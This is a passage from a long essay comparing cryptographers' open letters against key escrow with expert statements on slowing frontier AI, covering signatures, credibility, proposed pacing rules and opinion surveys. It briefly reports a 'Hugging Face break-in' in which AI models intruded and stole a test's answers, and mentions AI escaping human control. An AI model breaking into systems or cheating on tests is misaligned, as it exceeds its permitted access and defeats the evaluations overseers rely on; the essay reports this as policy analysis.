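Each claim in a joint statement can drive away people who reject it, so a stronger statement usually gets fewer signatures from any given group. Nobody tested a version of the July statement with "stop" in it, but the signatories' comments support thezvi's judgment. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed while saying he was "not in favor of stopping". Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40 percent, though he said his numbers changed from day to day. McCoy probably would not have signed a statement that expressed Thomas's view.

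People can object to how dangerous a statement says AI is, or to how much it asks governments and companies to do. The May 2023 declaration warned of "extinction" but asked for no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. They had not signed the pause letter two months earlier, which asked their companies to stop work temporarily. The July 2026 statement said less about the danger than the 2023 declaration but made a more specific request.

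The trade-off between making a strong demand and getting many signatures applies within a fixed group, such as the staff of frontier companies, whose names are valuable because there are few of them. The superintelligence statement combined a strong demand with more than 134,000 signatures, but anyone could sign it.

Broad wording gives officials less to act on. The July statement doesn't specify whether its signatories would support a 10 percent slowdown or a complete halt. Leicht complained in November that nobody knew how pacing would work in practice, which let opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want. Soares's objection is partly that officials who read only the mild version may prepare for a mild problem. The cryptographers had an easier task because they could strongly oppose a published proposal without committing to an alternative.

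### How governments could check a slowdown

In August 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, tried to supply the missing details. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed four options, which it described as tentative.

The simplest proposal was a temporary halt to improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, which would leave none for training.

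Under the second option, companies would have to spend a minimum share on customers, such as 70 percent, and a minimum share on safety research, such as 25 percent, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Outside auditors would check the shares. Because it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. They would then gain little by using that share to get ahead of competitors, and outsiders could spot obvious cheating. The government would measure the models' capabilities separately and adjust the shares if progress remained too fast.

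A third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would lengthen the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Auditors would have to tell AI research apart from the company's ordinary programming, which is difficult when the same model does both.

The last option was a legal limit on risk, such as a less than 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by independent assessors. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to meet the limit. But a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to about 11 percent over a year, and the assessors would face the same disagreement that leads experts to give very different estimates of extinction risk.

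Lifland and colleagues thought the US government could require companies to do some of this immediately. The July signatories said the world lacks the tools, but they were writing about the entire frontier, including China. The AI Futures researchers argued that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal better ones.

Others disagreed about how to deal with China. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed leaving China for later and starting with an agreement between American companies, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate delays. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the statement, argued in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that verification would be difficult but that Chinese companies were easier to watch because they publish their models. If they stopped publishing,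 outsiders would notice. But a company could publish a weaker model and keep a stronger one secret.

In *stop ai march*, Sloan describes protesters making a simpler request outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. A lab would have to stop only if its competitors did too, which answers the objection that no company can risk slowing down alone. The labs would still need some way to verify that the others had paused.

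Requests became stronger within weeks of the July statement. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, which the July signatories had not asked for. Major developers backed him, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay on 30 November. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wanted an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown.

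### RAND's comparison of encryption and AI

In a 2024 RAND report, Vermeer examined what AI policy could learn from nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He called the history of encryption policy a "cautionary tale". In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to restrict academic research on cryptography, but in 1979 it began talks with universities that led to an agreement on a limited security review. The agreement collapsed as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of decisions. The government continued to use export controls, which cost American companies sales, left weak encryption in widely used products, and did not stop determined users from getting strong encryption.

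He saw two main similarities between encryption and AI. Both have civilian and military uses, and both end up as software, which is easy to copy. He also noted differences, including the larger security risks people attribute to AI. He advised governments to be wary of any policy that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to avoid setting national security against economic strength. Policy would also need government and industry to agree on acceptable behaviour.

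By 2026 the warning about software still held for models whose weights anyone can download. A government cannot recall copies already downloaded, any more than it could recall encryption programs in the 1990s. The warning held less well for models that companies keep on their own servers. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. The government could force this because customers used the models remotely and had no copies.

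Pacing also relies less on controlling software than the encryption controls in Vermeer's example did. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer can write an encryption program. Vermeer suggested that rules like those for nuclear technology might suit AI that needs substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. Pacing would lose this advantage if developers learned to build dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

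His warning about economic strength is still relevant because the main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. But in the 1990s, companies and cryptographers resisted restrictions the government wanted, while in July 2026 company employees asked the government to prepare restrictions on their own work.

Genetic engineering is a closer parallel. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks, and researchers everywhere observed the halt. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. Later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos were less successful because more people and money were involved and the dispute was partly about ethics. Frontier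 AI also has few developers, but far more money is at stake than in the research of the 1970s, and experts still disagree about the danger.

Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI was unlikely to work without such agreement, but that an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks might change this. The industry as a whole did not stop after the Hugging Face break-in, but this is limited evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster, because the intruding models stole the answers to a test and killed nobody.

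## Who signed, and why they were believed or doubted

An official who cannot check a technical argument has to judge the people making it. Signers are more credible if they know the exact question, have nothing to gain from the outcome, and give their genuine names. They are also more credible if they took a risk by signing, because people rarely take risks for a claim they don't believe. These qualities are hard to combine. The people who know most about frontier AI mostly work for the companies that sell it, and an employee's signature is harder to verify if they sign anonymously to avoid retaliation.

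### The 41 names on the Clipper letter

CPSR listed the signatories of the January 1994 letter in three groups, but people with a commercial interest appeared in two of them.

| Group on the letter | At universities | At companies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and civil liberties organisations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cryptographers and security experts | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Industry and academia | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
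| Total | 13 | 13 | 15 | 41 |

The letter contained little cryptography. The signatories objected that surveillance agencies had developed the plan in secret and that parts of it were still classified. They argued that the chip would be voluntary only in name, because the government's influence on the market would leave little room for competing standards. The cryptographers had authority on secrecy, since their field tests a cipher by letting others attack it. The companies knew more about the market but had money at stake.

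Jim Bidzos had the clearest commercial interest. He ran RSA Data Security, whose encryption products would have to compete with a government-backed chip. Ronald Rivest, who also signed, had co-invented the method behind those products. The signatories made the commercial argument openly, writing that commercial firms would face "extensive government obstacles". CPSR gave affiliations for identification only, so the companies had not endorsed the letter.

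Even without the company employees, the signers included Martin Hellman of Stanford, Bart Preneel of Leuven, five other university cryptographers, and privacy campaigners with no products to sell. Carl Pomerance, listed under academia, was a leading expert on factoring large numbers, the problem on which RSA's security depends. No single interest explains why all these people agreed. But CPSR, which opposed Clipper, coordinated the letter, so we can't tell from the list how many experts disagreed.

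False names were unlikely in such a small field. The letter went out on 25 January as *Request to withdraw Clipper* (1994) on a mailing list for developers of encrypted email, many of whom would have known the signatories. CPSR then invited the public to sign the letter through its *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper*. People signed by emailing "I oppose Clipper" and received a confirmation, so anyone whose address a prankster had used would at least have found out.

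### The core that kept signing

Four of the 18 experts, Whitfield Diffie, Peter Neumann, Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, later co-wrote the reports of 1997, 2015 and 2021. In 2023, Preneel helped organise the first scientists' letter on the CSA Regulation, 29 years after he signed the one on Clipper.

The signers' persistence makes a commercial motive less likely, since Diffie and Schneier changed employers without changing their view. It also lets officials compare the group's earlier warnings with what happened later. But a signature is weak evidence against a plan if the signer would have opposed any plan, and a government could fairly ask what design these experts would ever accept. The reports also represent fewer than 40 separate opinions, because 11 of the 14 people who wrote the 2021 report had also written the 2015 one. This is less of a problem for the letters on the CSA Regulation,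 which hundreds of people from dozens of countries signed.

### The panel that saw the secrets

Officials could always reply that critics would change their minds if they saw the classified evidence. In June 1996 someone on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for encryption activists, quoted a new report's response to this argument in a post titled *If you knew what we knew*.

A 16-member committee wrote the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The council, which advises the US government on science, had chosen the members for their expertise and "with regard for appropriate balance". The 13 members with security clearance concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. They wrote that secret material often mattered in specific cases but was "neither essential to the big picture" nor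 necessary for deciding the general direction of policy.

The 1994 signatories could not have established this, because they had not seen the classified material. The 13 members with clearance had seen it, and they had no obvious reason to side with the activists. Readers and the three members without clearance still had to trust them.

The committee was also more believable because it gave each side something. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that policy come from open public discussion, but it accepted that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations. It wanted export controls relaxed rather than abolished. Products with 56-bit keys would be easy to export, and stronger ones would go quickly to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted data when the law required it. Keeping some controls would "buy time"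 for national security agencies, the same phrase AI company staff used in 2026 when they asked for a way to slow development. *Confronting a Crisis*, in the magazine Reason, called the committee's criticism of export controls surprising.

In AI, companies hold most of the secrets. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported in October on a new open letter whose signatories also wanted AI breaches made public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has been the closest equivalent to the 1996 panel. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and it published a detailed report in late August. But METR had access because the company under investigation had invited it, whereas the panel's clearances did not depend on the companies or campaigners in the debate.

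### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute had much more trouble with signatures than CPSR did. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the pause letter's list before its official release, though neither had signed. Altman's name was especially misleading because it suggested that the head of OpenAI wanted to halt his own company's work. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, said it had removed both names and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's.

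Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that the false names on the letter also included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed it. Commenters on the *FLI open letter* thread of the forum LessWrong noticed that Xi's entry misspelled "People's Republic". One commenter thought that checking emails would delay prominent signatures by 6 to 48 hours but preserve trust in the list.

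The institute said someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people had maliciously added names before the list was ready. It stopped displaying new signatures while its staff caught up. It now marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration that they signed.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute later showed only 31,810. The checks probably account for much of the difference.

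The prominent signatures Gorrell checked, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, were real. Still, several people working in AI told him that some of the names had shocked them and that they "didn't trust any of it". The fake signatures didn't weaken the argument for a pause, but the letter contained so little argument that it relied mostly on its list of names to persuade people.

### Why people signed the pause letter

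Genuine signatures can also mislead readers. In a study for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them by speaking to the researchers.

Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read all of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he expected the letter to have public impact because of who was signing it.

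These signatories all agreed that AI was moving too fast, and they used the letter to tell others. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves, so he wanted to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, would have done a lot to persuade one person to take the risks more seriously.

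The signatures were good evidence that many researchers were worried about the pace of AI, but not that they believed in the pause or feared extinction. However, only about a quarter of the people contacted for the study took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves.

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the text after consulting experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories by the end of March 2023, but people can hold either title without having studied how AI might escape control.

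Expertise on AI risk specifically is hard to identify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to study safety, in which case the safety specialists' greater concern is weaker evidence of the risk.

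### Company heads who warn about their own products

The heads of AI companies know their systems better than most outsiders, and they have the most to gain from building them. In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council about the recent AI incidents. Bengio also spoke, and thought their speeches were very similar to his. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admitted the risk of catastrophe and said they were locked in a race, but offered "no convincing technical solutions".

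A manufacturer that calls its product dangerous would normally lose customers, so the warning seems to go against its own interests. Critics answer that the warning advertises the product's power and may lead to rules that favour large firms. The manufacturer's conduct is a better guide than either argument. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted having no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI, and that it had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

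The Future of Life Institute took a kinder view in 2023, saying it believed that the labs' leaders would like a pause but felt they had to compete. That is plausible, because a chief executive who expects rivals to go ahead anyway can sincerely fear the technology and think it safer to be in front. Such a warning is believable, but it gives little reason to expect the company to make sacrifices, and signing the May 2023 declaration required none.

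### What speaking out has cost

Philip Zimmermann signed the 1994 letter while under criminal investigation. In 1991 he had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies spread abroad over the internet, and US investigators considered whether this amounted to exporting munitions without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The case was still contentious that November. According to *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996), someone at a talk on the National Research Council's report asked, perhaps mockingly, about the State Department's failure to prosecute him.

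The government investigated Zimmermann because of his software, not because he signed, and the professors who signed with him risked much less. But the investigation made it hard to dismiss his opposition as posturing.

AI researchers have mainly had to worry about their employers. In 2024, 13 people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed an open letter often called the "right to warn" letter. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Only seven gave their names. The other six may have had good reason to stay anonymous, but outsiders could not examine their experience or motives. In July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees'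 statement on pacing, about a quarter of the first-day signatories were still anonymous.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports, such as *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026), said the company had accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

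The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected, without giving details, to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

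Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide. Who is right matters less for the effect on other employees. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, a concern that Dent (2026) summed up as a "chilling" effect in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Anyone at OpenAI considering signing a critical statement now has to weigh those dismissals.

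Legal protection would help only some whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that a worker may be unable to tell whether a system is dangerous enough to break a rule until the company has released it. Whistleblowers also often suffer stress that seems to affect their decisions. The study therefore proposes an official body that could advise people before they report.

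Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Unlike earlier departures, this one drew public support from key staff still at the company, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

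On 8 October Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), telling researchers, including some he had trained, that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He admitted that staff had far more information and resources than the public, which was a reason to stay. He also wrote that "motivated reasoning" had led him to play down colleagues' warnings for years, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. If that bias is common, people who build AI will tend to understate its dangers, and warnings from them deserve extra weight.

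Bengio was not a neutral adviser, though, because he was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Researchers who take his advice become independent of the companies, but they no longer see the newest models, so their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

### Whom the public trusts about AI

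Americans trust scientists more than companies to make decisions about AI, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Morning Consult polled 1,501 US adults for it in May 2026.

| Group | Trusted "a lot" or "some" |
|---|---|
| Independent scientists | 54 percent |
| The general public | 47 percent |
| State governments | 41 percent |
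| Congress | 36 percent |

Only 13 percent trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent did not trust them at all. Yet on AI regulation, 26 percent preferred a company head's judgment to that of their member of Congress, while 34 percent preferred the member of Congress. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the company head.

An earlier survey of 2,000 adults, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), had similar results. University researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one respondent in five trusted nobody. Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how companies develop advanced AI, with technology companies fourth. The institute was campaigning against superintelligence at the time,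 and the pollsters described advanced AI and its risks to respondents before questioning them, so the answers about regulation may be less representative than those about trust.

Not everyone trusts scientists equally. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that opinion on AI was not polarised, but that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Distrust is a bigger problem for the media that report on expert statements. When Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked people whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust exceeded trust by 22 points for news organisations and by 14 points for AI companies.

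A letter from university scientists therefore starts with more credibility than a warning from company heads. It is less clear how much people trust company researchers, because these surveys cover chief executives or companies, or group executives with engineers.

### Whether warnings of extinction change opinion

Critics of the AI statements often object that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms, such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms.

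That is strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether such warnings draw away funding or regulators' attention, which are more limited. The experiments also varied the message but not who delivered it, so they cannot show how much a famous scientist's signature adds.

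Worrying people is different from getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst and those about jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see themselves in a story about the whole species.

A longer encounter can have a larger effect, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimated risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts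 raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public, and there was no comparison group. The second survey directly followed the event, so the study cannot show whether the change lasted.

Real incidents may persuade people more than expert authority does. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups on how to talk about AI risk. The researchers had planned to start with people's existing concerns and work up to catastrophe, but *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that participants found catastrophic risks plausible only after hearing a real example of harm. When the researchers told them about the Hugging Face break-in, participants compared it to films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script's acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like Hollywood may have prompted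 the comparison.

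## How far the experts agreed

An official who trusts the people behind a statement still has to find out whether other experts agree with them. Experts can agree on the facts, such as whether an encryption design has a flaw or how likely AI is to escape human control. They can agree on policy, meaning what a government or company should do. They can also agree on priorities, meaning which harm matters most when reducing one worsens another. Two engineers may expect the same risk from key escrow and still disagree about building it, because one of them cares more about keeping wiretaps possible.

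Cryptographers have mostly agreed on the facts and on policy, and the few public dissenters differed mainly on priorities. In 2023, AI researchers openly disagreed about facts, policy and priorities. By late 2026, many company researchers had agreed on one narrow policy question.

### Denning and the Skipjack review

In 1993 the US government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, the Clipper chip's classified cipher. The best known was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that, in the next 30 to 40 years, anyone would break the cipher by trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the standard civilian cipher, and each extra bit doubles the work. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking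 Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking the civilian cipher was in 1993.

They also found no significant risk of a shortcut, but the evidence for this was weaker. Dozens of people at the National Security Agency (NSA) had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The five reviewers had about a month, so they mostly studied how the agency had tested the cipher and ran some tests of their own. Outsiders could check the result only after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Academic cryptographers soon found a shortcut for a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 steps, but it did not work on the full cipher, so the panel had been right by a narrow margin.

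The review did little to settle the dispute over Clipper because the critics' main objections were to things it did not cover. The reviewers put off judging the rest of the system, including the data field that let police listen in, and Blaze found a flaw in that field the following year. Denning supported escrow to preserve police wiretaps. She argued in print and in public debates that police used wiretaps sparingly and against serious crime, and that they would lose them if strong encryption spread without escrow.

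Martin Hellman's case shows how an expert could accept the cipher and reject the policy. He suggested tests for Skipjack, and Denning took his suggestions into account when she ran her own tests at the NSA. Six months after the review, he signed the letter asking President Clinton to withdraw Clipper.

### Ray Ozzie's proposal

In 2015, critics of exceptional access complained that officials had never offered a design. Two years later Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, began showing one to experts. His scheme, CLEAR, applied only to locked phones. Each phone would encrypt its storage key with the manufacturer's public key and keep the result where police could reach it. Officers with a court order would make the phone display this encrypted key, then send it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would decrypt it with a private key and return the storage key, and the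 phone would unlock.

Unlocking would also permanently stop the phone from changing anything in its memory. This would preserve the evidence and make the phone unusable, so a border guard or spy could not easily unlock a phone without its owner noticing.

In January 2018 Ozzie presented the scheme at Columbia University, where the computer scientist Eran Tromer found a flaw on the spot. An attacker could make a victim's phone display its encrypted key, copy the key, and alter a second phone of the same model to display the copy. The attacker would then arrange for police to seize the second phone and ask the manufacturer to open it. The manufacturer would decrypt the victim's key and send it back, and the altered phone would relay it to the attacker.

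Steven Bellovin, who attended the presentation, wrote in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that several well-known cryptographers had heard the scheme the previous May and missed the flaw behind Tromer's attack. He expected the scheme to have other flaws. The attack did not rule out a better version, since designers can often repair a single flaw, but it showed that approval from a room of experts was weak evidence of safety.

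Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues then assessed the scheme in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework* (2018), using a list of questions from an official study of encryption policy. They pointed out that a thief with the manufacturer's private key could open any phone the manufacturer made, and that a criminal could install an app to encrypt files a second time. Other countries would probably demand unlocking centres on their own soil. Police would also have to pay for the manufacturer's staff and for each phone they destroyed, probably several hundred dollars a phone.

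Ozzie responded to the worry about theft by arguing that manufacturers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates. Critics replied in Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie’s crypto proposal* (2018) that companies would use access keys much more often than signing keys, which would make access keys much harder to protect.

Bellovin and colleagues called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea". They accepted that a safe enough version was possible but did not find it plausible, so they disagreed with Ozzie about how likely it was to succeed. They answered most of the official questions by saying they could not tell, because Ozzie had not worked out the details. That is a good reason not to pass a law based on the scheme, but a weaker reason to abandon it.

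Ozzie received a lot of attention for a single dissenter. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Ray Ozzie’s Key-Escrow Proposal Does Not Solve the Encryption Debate*, complained that a Wired article of nearly 5,000 words gave critics only three paragraphs at the end.

### The Carnegie working group

In 2018 the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, and Princeton University brought together 21 people to discuss encryption in private. At least nine had held senior US government posts, among them former deputy directors of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. Only a few were computer scientists, but two of them, Ronald Rivest and Susan Landau, had co-written *Keys Under Doormats*.

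The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) advised against any policy change that would give police access to messages in transit, at least for the time being. The Carnegie group could find no promising way to provide that access, because storing the key to each message would destroy forward secrecy and create a huge target for thieves.

The group thought data on phones was a more promising subject. A phone could hold its own spare key, and police might need to have the phone in hand to extract it, so a thief could not open thousands of phones remotely. The group listed principles for judging any such scheme, including that the means of opening one phone should be useless for opening others, with no master key. Ozzie's design would seem to fail this test because it relied on the manufacturer's private key.

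The members agreed that developers could build systems that give a third party access. They reported "significant disagreement" about whether the law should require such access, and they endorsed no design. On his website, Rivest lists the Carnegie Endowment group's papers as "not policy positions".

In the discussion, the experts agreed on more of the facts than the public argument had suggested. A former FBI general counsel signed a paper advising against access to messages in transit, and Landau and Rivest, two of the best-known critics of escrow, treated access to phones as an open question. This did not mean they had changed sides, since they had rejected Ozzie's scheme the year before.

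### The size of the cryptographers' dissent

Others have surveyed AI researchers about extinction, but nobody appears to have surveyed cryptographers about exceptional access. The available counts suggest that few support it. Fewer than a handful of respondents supported Clipper in the 1993 consultation. Around 2017 three computer scientists, Ozzie, Stefan Savage and Ernest Brickell, put forward designs for opening phones. Brickell had been one of the five Skipjack reviewers. By comparison, 15 experts wrote the 2015 report opposing exceptional access, and hundreds have signed the letters criticising the CSA Regulation.

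Boing Boing (2018) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that "so few of us" would bet on large-scale key escrow because "we've thought about it and we don't think it will work". Green co-wrote the 2015 report, so he was not neutral, but other cryptographers had a strong incentive to prove him wrong, since publishing a secure escrow system would make them famous.

These counts probably miss some people. Someone who thinks a narrow scheme for phones might be acceptable has no letter to sign, and anyone who publishes a design can expect colleagues to attack it. Cryptographers who work for intelligence agencies rarely take part in public debate. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did so in 2018, when they suggested that messaging companies could silently add an officer to an encrypted conversation.

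Experts' views also varied with the design of the system. Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, was one of the five who criticised CLEAR in 2018. Three years later he helped to design the cryptography in Apple's plan to scan photographs for child abuse images, which *Bugs in Our Pockets* then criticised. There was therefore some disagreement behind the public consensus about access to phones and about how narrow a system could be, but there is little sign that many experts privately supported giving police access to everyone's messages.

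### The split over AI in 2023

AI researchers began to disagree in public within days of the pause letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". VentureBeat reported that it drew thousands of viewers.

They disagreed with the letter mainly about the facts. LeCun thought it very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build superintelligent machines and yet fail to give them good objectives. Ng thought the letter's account of the dangers was sensational. He also argued that a six-month pause would make little difference when human-level AI was decades away, and that only governments could enforce a pause, which would harm competition even more.

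Ng's point about enforcement has held up, since no lab paused voluntarily. His timescale looks much less reliable now that many company scientists think they could be close to automating AI research. LeCun's argument depends on developers being able to choose a system's objectives precisely. Later experiments count against this, because narrow training changed a model's behaviour far more broadly than intended, though they do not show that developers will never learn to do better.

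Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected mainly to the letter's priorities. The Future of Life Institute had cited their paper on "stochastic parrots" in support of the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media as such. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that the letter left out harms already happening. They named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

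They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and to answer for what their products do. They agreed with the pause letter that decisions should not rest with technology leaders, but they did not want academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted moderators traumatised by filtering AI output and artists whose work companies had taken to have a say.

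Part of their case was the factual claim that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do, and that part has held up worst. Their argument about priorities does not depend on it, since a person can believe that AI is powerful and still want regulators to deal with exploited workers first.

That summer BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, gathered over 1,300 signatures for *The future of AI*, a letter meant to counter "AI doom". The signatories wrote that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would do a great deal of good, provided that people made the right choices about how to build and use it. This condition weakens the denial considerably, because most people who fear extinction also think that good decisions could prevent it. Like many supporters of the pause letter, the signatories wanted professional standards, a code of conduct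 and properly funded regulation. They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and several business leaders, so the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

### The spread of opinion in surveys

Surveys show a wider spread of opinion than the two camps suggested by the rival letters of 2023. In the large survey that October, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. The half who answered 5 percent or less can have added at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

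Some of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. So two experts could differ fivefold about the danger only because they expected different rates of progress.

Researchers may now agree more widely on policy than on the danger. In the newest survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The surveys had different respondents and wording, so comparing them does not show how many researchers changed their minds.

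### The letters on SB 1047

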